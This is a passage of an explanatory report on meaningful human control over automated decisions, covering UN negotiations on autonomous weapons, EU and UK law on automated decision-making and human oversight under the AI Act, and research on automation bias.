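Meaningful human control became popular as a way to prevent responsibility gaps, but some philosophers think that this is the wrong target. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, proposed that the debate should move from responsibility gaps to control gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps cannot even exist:

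1. In a responsibility gap, blame is fitting but no human can be blamed.
2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
3. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
4. Therefore, if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone, and the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself.

They suggest people believe in these gaps because they forget that some harm is nobody's fault, or overlook someone who is indirectly to blame. They may be right about many cases, including the agency's. But their argument depends on the definition in step 1. If a responsibility gap is instead defined as a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility, blame need not be fitting and there is no contradiction.

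Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's alternative does not depend on this argument. They say a control gap exists when the causal control that an agent actually has "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate". They use risk to decide how much control is enough. A careful driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes may do as much damage as a drunk driver, but only the drunk driver exposed other people to an unacceptable risk. The people who design, make and regulate an artificial agent have a duty to close its control gaps. If they fail and the agent causes harm as a result, they are in principle indirectly to blame.

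Meaningful human control is one of four ways to close a control gap. The others are to make the machine a moral agent, to add safety barriers such as a daily limit on flags, and to restrict where and how the machine operates, for example with a law against automated suspensions. One advantage of looking for control gaps is that they can exist before anyone is harmed, as the agency's did on the day it switched on the software.

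Defenders of meaningful human control can accept much of this, since they also want people to design systems carefully before they are used. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject the view that the responsibility gap is a false problem, and they doubt that new technical or legal tools alone can solve it. They have a good point about what happens after a harm. Suppose the agency closed its control gap and one claimant still lost her payments through bad luck. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could call this a blameless accident, but she would still be entitled to an explanation.

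In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp suggests replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Veluwenkamp's 2022 paper had already separated the question of whether the right person is responsible from whether anyone can tell who that is. At the agency, the director is responsible, but the claimant on the phone to a caseworker has no easy way to find that out.

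## Human control in the negotiations on autonomous weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a weapons campaign by the British group Article 36, which brought it into the debate in 2013, when governments were starting to discuss "killer robots" that could find and attack targets by themselves. The group wanted to rule out token control, such as a soldier firing whenever a computer prompt appears.

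States took up the subject the same year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016, then set up a group of governmental experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

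### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The word "meaningful" sets a demanding standard for human control, because it implies that a person can be in charge of a weapon and still have too little control over it. The United States prefers to speak of judgement. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). An officer can use her judgement when deciding to launch a missile that nobody can recall, but she has no control over it after launch.

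The Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch chaired the expert group. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked governments in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance beforehand.

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" allows the degree of human involvement to vary with the situation. A gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea might need only an officer who decides when to switch it on, while a drone over a town might need someone watching it constantly. The phrase was also a convenient compromise, since it includes both the campaigners' "control" and the Americans' "judgement" and sets no fixed minimum of either.

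Some campaigners saw this as a defeat. The website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September 2026 session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Human Rights Watch, however, told the group that the choice of term mattered less than what it described. That seems right, because "meaningful" is vague too, and an officer can't work out what to do from either word until somebody lists the measures that make up control.

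### The draft of December 2025

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports, so the elements could end up in a treaty or in a political declaration. In den Bosch collected them in a "rolling text" and kept revising it. The version of 18 December 2025 is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), where LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems, the official term.

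It defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Suppose an officer sends an armed drone to search a road for armoured vehicles. She sets the description of the target, and the drone identifies matching vehicles and attacks them without her involvement. The drone falls under the definition, which still applies when an operator only sets the parameters of the target or when a weapon can be used just to destroy equipment.

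Human Rights Watch worried that the word "identify" could narrow the definition. A government might argue, for example, that its weapon only selects from objects that another system has already identified. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* raises a similar concern about an earlier version, in which "an integrated combination" could suggest a single machine, although the sensor, software and weapon may be in different places. The December text uses "functionally integrated" instead, which seems to solve this problem.

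The draft prohibits the use of weapons that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought. It also prohibits using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as that law requires. For all other autonomous weapons, states should ensure human judgement and control through measures that include the following:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
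- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for example because they limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including by learning while in use.
- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

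The limits reduce what the officer has to foresee. If her drone searches five kilometres of road for two hours, she can find out beforehand who is likely to be there. If it searches for a week, it might encounter a column of refugees that nobody considered when she approved the mission. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, such limits help meet the tracking condition, while the chain of command helps meet the tracing condition.

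The rule against unsupervised changes deals with the kind of machine that worried Matthias. An officer's approval of an attack on armoured vehicles means little if the drone can learn during the flight to attack lorries as well.

States should also test these weapons in realistic conditions, train their operators and guard against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

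The draft has two weaknesses. It sets no maximum for any of the limits, so one week of operation and 500 attacks would still count as limits. As Human Rights Watch pointed out, it also does not clearly prohibit weapons that lack human control. It only lists what states should do to preserve that control.

### Responsibility that "cannot be transferred to machines"

Under the draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals always remain responsible and accountable for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This addresses the responsibility gap but does not settle it, because showing that a machine cannot be responsible does not show that anyone else is. Sparrow also thought that a machine could not be responsible, and he concluded that nobody was.

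The sentence also covers people's decisions, not everything the weapon does. Suppose the drone destroys a farmer's tractor and kills the driver. The officer is responsible for the decision to launch. If she knew that the software often mistook tractors for armoured vehicles, that decision was wrong and she is to blame for the death. But if every test had gone well and no tractor had used the road for months, her decision may have been reasonable, and the sentence doesn't imply that anyone else is to blame.

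The rest of that part of the draft is more practical. It requires states to ensure individual accountability, including through a human chain of command, and to have effective procedures for investigating possible violations of the law. States should also train personnel and give them interfaces they can understand. If the officer's screen had shown the software's confidence level for each type of vehicle, she could not easily claim ignorance afterwards.

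In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomes the sentence about machines but insists that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. The group Article 36 similarly thinks that control is what ensures accountability, and that some of the separate assertions about accountability might fit better among the rules on control. Both are right to put control first, since it is unfair to declare an officer responsible for a weapon she could not understand or limit.

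### What was left in September 2026

The draft became stronger in one respect and then weaker in another. An older version had called for weapons whose effects were "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for them. Human Rights Watch complained that the December draft lacked this requirement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, reported in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that similar requirements were back by July 2026 but that the restriction to military targets had disappeared.

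The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session of 3 September, records In den Bosch explaining why he had removed a paragraph on the manufacture of unlawful weapons. He said some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum it needed and warned against further cuts.

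On the final day, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors, according to IANS's summary of a Washington Post report. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. The diplomats removed the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable, the reference to ethical considerations, and a provision for humans to review military targets identified by AI. Human Rights Watch said the text had also lost its references to traceability, explainability, and the design and development of the weapons.

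The group then adopted its report by consensus, and delegations discussed it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference. In a transcript of that discussion, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, several governments list what they had gained and lost.

| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
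| Definition | Weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention | Kept, with more detail about who chooses the targets |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Kept, but as "control and human judgment" |
| Ethical considerations | A human gives them due regard | Dropped |
| Changes of mission | The system cannot make significant changes without human intervention | Dropped |
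| Targets | Military objects only | Already missing from the July draft |
| Manufacture and acquisition | States "shall refrain" if they could not use the weapon lawfully | Dropped on 3 September |
| Modified weapons | States should review major changes for compliance with the law | Dropped |
| Accountability | Duties to train, investigate and keep a human chain of command | A part on accountability remains, but France wants more work on how to apply it |

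The new wording of the human role could affect what counts as control. Three days before the adoption, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In "control and human judgment", the control could be a technical feature of the weapon, such as a timer. That might be harmless if people set the timer sensibly, but it is not what the campaigners meant.

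The definition probably fared best in the negotiations. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last afternoon that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on the system's purpose or main function. A state therefore cannot exempt a weapon by saying it bought it for something else.

He also distinguished two ways of choosing targets. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a "specific group of targets". If they name only a category, such as armoured vehicles, and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the weapon falls under the definition, as the officer's drone does. This distinction is sensible because an officer who has picked out a formation knows much more about what she is attacking.

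The loss of traceability and of the rule on changes of mission probably weakens responsibility the most. Without records, investigators may be unable to tell whether the tractor's driver died because of faulty software, a bad order or chance. Without the rule, an officer can truthfully say that the drone carried out a different mission from the one she approved. The loss of "predictable" may matter less, since humanitarian law already forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit.

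Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, found that the report also places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous functions. They recommend stronger technical standards and continuous legal review of weapons that change materially. Under the OECD's standards, by contrast, a company should deal with harm its products contribute to, even when a customer is the immediate cause.

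Governments disagreed about the result. The United States praised the definition and the paragraphs on control and human judgement as major progress. Austria said that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute, but still considered the report a solid basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

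### Does existing law already assign responsibility?

The argument about wording stems from a dispute over whether new law is necessary. Russia says that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it has seen no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also expects such weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. It accepts that human control is important for obeying the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

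Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. It does not think they require constant direct control over a weapon, and it opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

The United States takes a less blunt position. It wants more detailed work on how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and proposes that states voluntarily tell one another how they carry out their obligations. At the review conference in November, it favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to the legal news service Jurist.

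The American position abroad is in some tension with American policy at home. The Xinhua journalist Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarises Washington Post reporting that several provisions of the Pentagon's directive resemble those that US diplomats helped to remove from the UN text. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September. The United States may simply object to other countries turning its own policy into law. It may also want to keep its options open.

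The states that want a treaty argue that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group in November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 supporters, but according to Jurist, some of them are only open to negotiating a treaty.

The ICRC wants two prohibitions that go beyond existing law. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using them would not pose a significant risk of violating the protections that humanitarian law gives to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would get hold of them.

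The second would allow autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank stays a military object, but a bus that may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the time a weapon finds it in the afternoon. Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on weapons that target people, and an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control.

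Supporters and opponents of a treaty agree that the law binds people and states, not machines, but each side has the stronger argument about a different kind of responsibility. A state is generally responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not a particular soldier is to blame, so opponents can fairly say that existing law identifies someone who must answer for the attack on the tractor. But a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and an officer who honestly expected the drone to attack only armoured vehicles would probably not have committed one. Existing law may therefore leave a culpability gap even where it makes the state responsible.

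New rules could narrow that gap by giving people specific duties. If a treaty limited such missions to two hours and the officer sent the drone out for a week, she would have broken a rule even if she had not foreseen that it might encounter a tractor. Opponents can reply that no single limit suits both a desert and a city, and that commanders must already take precautions in every attack. But a general duty to take precautions does not specify how much an officer must know about her drone or how long she may leave it unsupervised.

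*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a study by the German Bundestag's research service, finds that autonomous weapons do not violate international law in principle. It discusses criteria for effective human control, including understanding the system, predicting its behaviour, monitoring it and being able to intervene, and treats swarms and weapons that have lost their data link as special cases. If lawyers for different governments have to settle these questions by interpreting general rules, they will probably reach different answers.

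### The review conference of November 2026

The treaty's supporters hoped the CCW's review conference would settle the matter. The UN General Assembly had already asked the CCW's members, in resolution 80/57, to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Early in the conference week in Geneva, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how little of the proposal survived, though Løvold is openly critical of the result. Russia began by blocking the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets around every operative part of the proposal, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".

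On Friday the majority started to make concessions. It first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", in place of a protocol, and later gave up that presumption too. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still contained a promise to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, and the group's task was to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus.

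The expert group has a two-year mandate for 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the text is drafted whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called this a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

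Thöni has a point, because the group had never before been asked to elaborate an instrument and not just its elements. But the same states that removed "negotiate" can refuse to make the finished text binding. Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. States did this with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which they negotiated outside the CCW when they failed to agree on them there.

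At the preparatory meeting in September, South Africa, South Korea and others had warned against splitting the talks between several forums. A separate treaty could be stricter, but Russia and the United States have shown little sign of joining it. It could still affect them indirectly if it made autonomous weapons harder to sell or to use alongside allies. The major military powers might accept a text negotiated in the CCW, but its rules may add little to what they already do.

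### AI that only recommends targets

An army can use AI to choose targets without using an autonomous weapon. Suppose the officer has, instead of the drone, software that examines aerial photographs and lists vehicles to attack. She approves each target, and a pilot drops the bomb. This system falls outside the definition because, although the software identifies targets and arguably selects them, it does not attack them, and people intervene before any attack.

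This kind of military AI is already in use on a large scale. IANS, citing the Washington Post, reports that the US military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people may have worked on the targets at the same time, so this rate doesn't show that anybody checked them carelessly. But the number of targets is almost the same as the benefits agency's daily number of flags, and in both cases the question is how much time a person had for each one.

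If the officer has only a few seconds for each vehicle, she is in the same position as the caseworker. The software may have misclassified the tractor as an armoured vehicle, and she may have no way to tell from her screen. Sparrow noticed this problem in 2007 in his example of a pilot who trusts an AI display. The case looks legally simpler than the drone's because a named person approved the attack, but it may be no simpler morally, since her approval added little to the software's output.

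The definition could even encourage such arrangements. An army could avoid the rules for autonomous weapons by adding a button to the drone and having an officer press it before each attack. The drone would no longer count as autonomous, so limits on the area, duration and number of attacks of autonomous weapons would not apply to it. Yet the officer might have less control than one who sent a fully autonomous drone to a small, empty area that she had studied carefully.

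Article 36 warns that automation bias puts meaningful control at risk and can make human decisions nominal. There is still a good practical reason to leave software that only recommends targets out of the definition of autonomous weapons. Armies use computers for almost everything, and a treaty covering every program that influences an attack would be even harder to agree on than one about autonomous weapons.

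But leaving it out means that a large part of the problem has no specific rules. The provision on human review of AI-identified targets came closest to addressing that part, and the negotiators deleted it. Even that provision would have needed more detail to be useful, such as how much time a reviewer must have for each target, what evidence she must see besides the software's output, and whether she can reject a target without justifying the delay.

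## Laws that require a human in automated decisions

Civilian law specifies some details that the weapons negotiators left out, such as what a reviewer must understand and what powers she must have. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the decision.

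Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it simply by having someone click a button after every automated recommendation and arguing that a human had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

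A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that calculating a score can itself be a decision, and SCHUFA calculated its scores by computer. The effects were significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A score therefore counts as an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

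The Court worried that any other reading would leave nobody to explain the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not. The benefits agency's caseworker also could not explain the claimant's suspension when she phoned to ask about it.

The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which organisations must obey even if nobody complains. This matters at the agency because many claimants may not know that software flagged them.

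Suppose the agency's caseworkers reject only five of the day's 1,000 flags. A flag then leads to a suspension 99.5 per cent of the time, much as a low score led to a refusal. A low rejection rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, since people checking a nearly perfect system would also reject very few flags. But the agency knows that its system is far from perfect.

If a court agreed that the flags were the real decisions, the agency would need a national law that authorised automated suspensions and provided safeguards. Without one, the suspensions would be unlawful even for people the agency was overpaying, because Article 22 restricts how an organisation makes a decision, even when the decision is correct.

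The agency could reply that it runs the software itself, whereas SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies and the Court stressed that three parties were involved. This reply is weak because the claimant loses her money either way. A better reply is that the Court never defined "strongly". If caseworkers looked into and rejected 60 flags a day, a court's ruling would be much harder to predict.

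### The Uber drivers in Amsterdam

In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what Uber's human reviewers had done. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts, ending their work for the company, after its software found signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had investigated the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and the drivers had no chance to give their side before they lost their accounts.

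These rulings do not bind courts in other countries, but they show how a court can examine a review without knowing what the reviewer was thinking. It also mattered that Uber had to produce the evidence, because a driver cannot see how the company's staff spend their time. If the claimant sued on the same basis, the agency would have to explain what its caseworkers do in 4.8 minutes. The caseworkers do not call the claimant or her employer, so their review sounds much like Uber's.

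### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to assess or predict things about a person.

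The Act does not define "meaningful" or mention the reviewer's time, training or power to disagree. If Parliament approves, ministers can make regulations on which kinds of case have or lack meaningful involvement. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector innovation body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, interprets human review as "more than a token gesture" and adds that it should be timely and competent.

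The British test is better worded than the EU's, but it matters less because Britain usually allows an organisation to make a significant decision by machine alone, while the EU prohibits this unless an exception applies. The British organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. British law is stricter about sensitive information such as health data. A British agency could therefore remove all ten caseworkers from decisions about unemployment benefit and offer a review afterwards, but it would find this harder with a disability benefit that depends on medical records.

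If the caseworker's 4.8 minutes on the file count as meaningful involvement, the agency does not owe the claimant these particular safeguards. Otherwise, it must let her obtain a human review. She may therefore be better off with an agency that openly automates its decisions than with one that adds a rushed caseworker and says a human decided. LOTI and Shoosmiths point out that other laws often require review and transparency too, so she would probably still have some protection.

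The same Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Under this test, the agency's decisions would clearly not count as entirely automated, because its caseworkers have a reject button.

### What the AI Act requires of providers

Article 22 and its British replacement are mainly about whether a person took part in a decision. The EU's AI Act also regulates the system and the organisation around it before anyone makes a decision. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, such as the agency's software.

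The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Human oversight was only an example of a safeguard in the OECD's clause 1.2(b), but Article 14 makes it compulsory. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the benefits software could display the main reason for each flag, and its instructions could limit how many flags a caseworker receives in a day.

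The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What overseers must be able to do | The position at the agency |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Caseworkers know the error rate but not that the software links job changes to overpayment |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen could help, but it would not give them more time |
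| Interpret the output correctly | Nobody has told them that a high score only means that a file resembles old cases |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | They may reject any flag but can properly check only 24 of their 100 |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Someone needs the power to switch off the software without interrupting everyone's payments |

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear providers will treat the duty as one of notification and only add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. In their view, the measures must work in practice because Article 14 requires effective oversight.

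They also point out that the Act does not mention the opposite mistake, distrusting a machine that is right. Lawmakers may have preferred overseers who reject too much to those who accept too much. That preference seems reasonable at the agency, where wrongly rejecting a flag costs some public money but wrongly confirming one can leave a claimant behind on her rent. It is less clearly right in medicine, where a doctor might ignore a correct warning about a tumour.

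Article 14 has a special rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching a visitor's face on camera to someone on a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception could remove the second check where people need it most.

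Adding a second reviewer also does not help much if neither has time to examine the case. If the agency required two caseworkers to confirm every flag but hired no more staff, they would have an average of 2.4 minutes for each check instead of 4.8.

### What the AI Act requires of deployers

The deployer is responsible for the workload of the people overseeing a high-risk AI system. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when they use the system to make or assist decisions about them.

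A deployer must tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use, if it has reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A director who read in the logs that 95 people a day were wrongly losing their benefits might therefore have to switch the software off without waiting for the next budget.

The 4.8 minutes are most relevant to the requirement for "support". The caseworkers have the authority to reject flags and could attend a course on the software, but they do not have time to use that authority or training. But Article 26 does not mention time. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, so the agency could argue that it may decide how many people to employ.

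That argument should fail, because the freedom to choose how to carry out oversight doesn't include making it impossible. But the claimant would have a much stronger case if the vendor's instructions specified 20 minutes for each flag, since the agency would then be breaking a clear instruction. The vendor has a commercial reason to leave the figure out, because a customer who reads it will realise that the software needs 42 caseworkers.

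Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how the Act divides these duties. Workload and working conditions, which the deployer controls, affect automation bias, yet the Act mentions this bias only among the provider's duties. They argue that courts should read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers must also address the causes they control.

### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. Most high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Parliament and the Council adopted the postponement on 8 July in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July and did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

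The rules for systems in sensitive areas such as benefits, hiring and education now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

The delay happened mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

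The agency may have until well after December 2027 to comply. A high-risk system already in use when the rules start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption depends on when the first copy of that type and model went on the market or into service. If the vendor sold its software to one agency in 2027, another agency could buy the same version in 2029 and use it for months without any duty under Article 26.

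The 2026 regulation also weakened a duty that already applied to all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support such knowledge but do not have to guarantee that any particular employee reaches a certain level.

Until the new dates arrive, the claimant would have to rely on Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment, or on her country's own law.

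### Do these laws reward a nominal reviewer?

Critics say that a law against fully automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a person, but little reason to let that person do anything. The agency would have to pay 42 salaries for a real check, but only ten for the appearance of one. The reviewer may even make things worse if her presence persuades everyone else to stop worrying. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

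The AI Act has a loophole of this kind. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a system in one of the sensitive areas can escape the high-risk rules if its provider decides that it poses no significant risk. One permitted ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". A provider might rely on this for software that looks for inconsistencies in marks a teacher has already given. But the teacher may change a fair mark because the software flagged it, and no authority has to approve the provider's decision beforehand. A provider can therefore promise human review and avoid the rules that would have made that review effective.

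The agency's vendor could not use this loophole, because the Act always treats a system in these areas as high-risk if it profiles people.

Defenders of these laws can reply that the laws demand much more than a person's presence. Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have competence, authority and support, and Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee. The courts in Luxembourg and Amsterdam also looked at what actually determined the outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier add that an organisation could comply with both articles and still make automated decisions under the GDPR. If well-trained caseworkers with full authority nearly always followed a system's score, the score could still count as the decision. So a nominal reviewer does not give an agency reliable legal protection.

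This is a good answer to the claim that the laws are badly written, but it is less convincing about enforcement. Awareness of a bias is a state of mind, and a single confirmed flag rarely shows whether the caseworker thought about it. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to checking whether oversight is effective.

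Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could instead examine the records of many decisions, including time stamps that may show a lack of attention. Time stamps are imperfect evidence, since someone can leave a file open without reading it, but the records would still be damaging for the agency. A caseworker there would need 33 hours to check one day's flags properly, so the log must show either that she hardly looked at most of her files or that she rushed nearly all of them.

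It also helps that the agency's decisions usually have a correct answer, because the law settles who is entitled to benefits. Other overseers make decisions where people disagree about the right answer, which makes it difficult to prove that a machine misled them. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss hiring software whose provider treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it falls below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If the software picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interviews, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's threshold. An overseer might still conclude that the selection was fair, and a court applying discrimination law would not have to accept that threshold.

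Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies. Testing each oversight arrangement by experiment would be the most thorough option, but they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive to require everywhere. Experiments on overseers also provide evidence on whether competence, authority and good design are enough for people to catch a machine's mistakes.

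A rule about time would be easier to enforce than one about awareness. The EDPS already recommends a maximum workload, but only as guidance. Lawmakers could require every deployer to declare, before it starts using a high-risk system, how long a proper check takes, how many checks it expects each day and how many people will do them. The agency would have had to declare 20 minutes, 1,000 flags and ten caseworkers, and a regulator could have refused to let it start using the system.

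## Whether people can oversee automated decisions

Giving caseworkers 20 minutes for each flag protects claimants only if people catch the software's mistakes when they have enough time. Lawmakers have mostly assumed that they do. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and similar texts from around the world and found that they rarely cite evidence for this assumption.

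### What researchers knew by 2024

Twenty of Green's 41 texts restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials are free to depart from an algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which usually means that the person can overrule the algorithm, understands it and considers other information.

Green compared these demands with the results of experiments and field studies, and concluded that people mostly cannot meet them. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, regularly overruled recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's output did not reliably help, and in some experiments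 it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

The judges often disagreed with the machine, but not because they had found its mistakes, so the rate of disagreement can be a misleading measure of oversight. In a more encouraging case that Green cites, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

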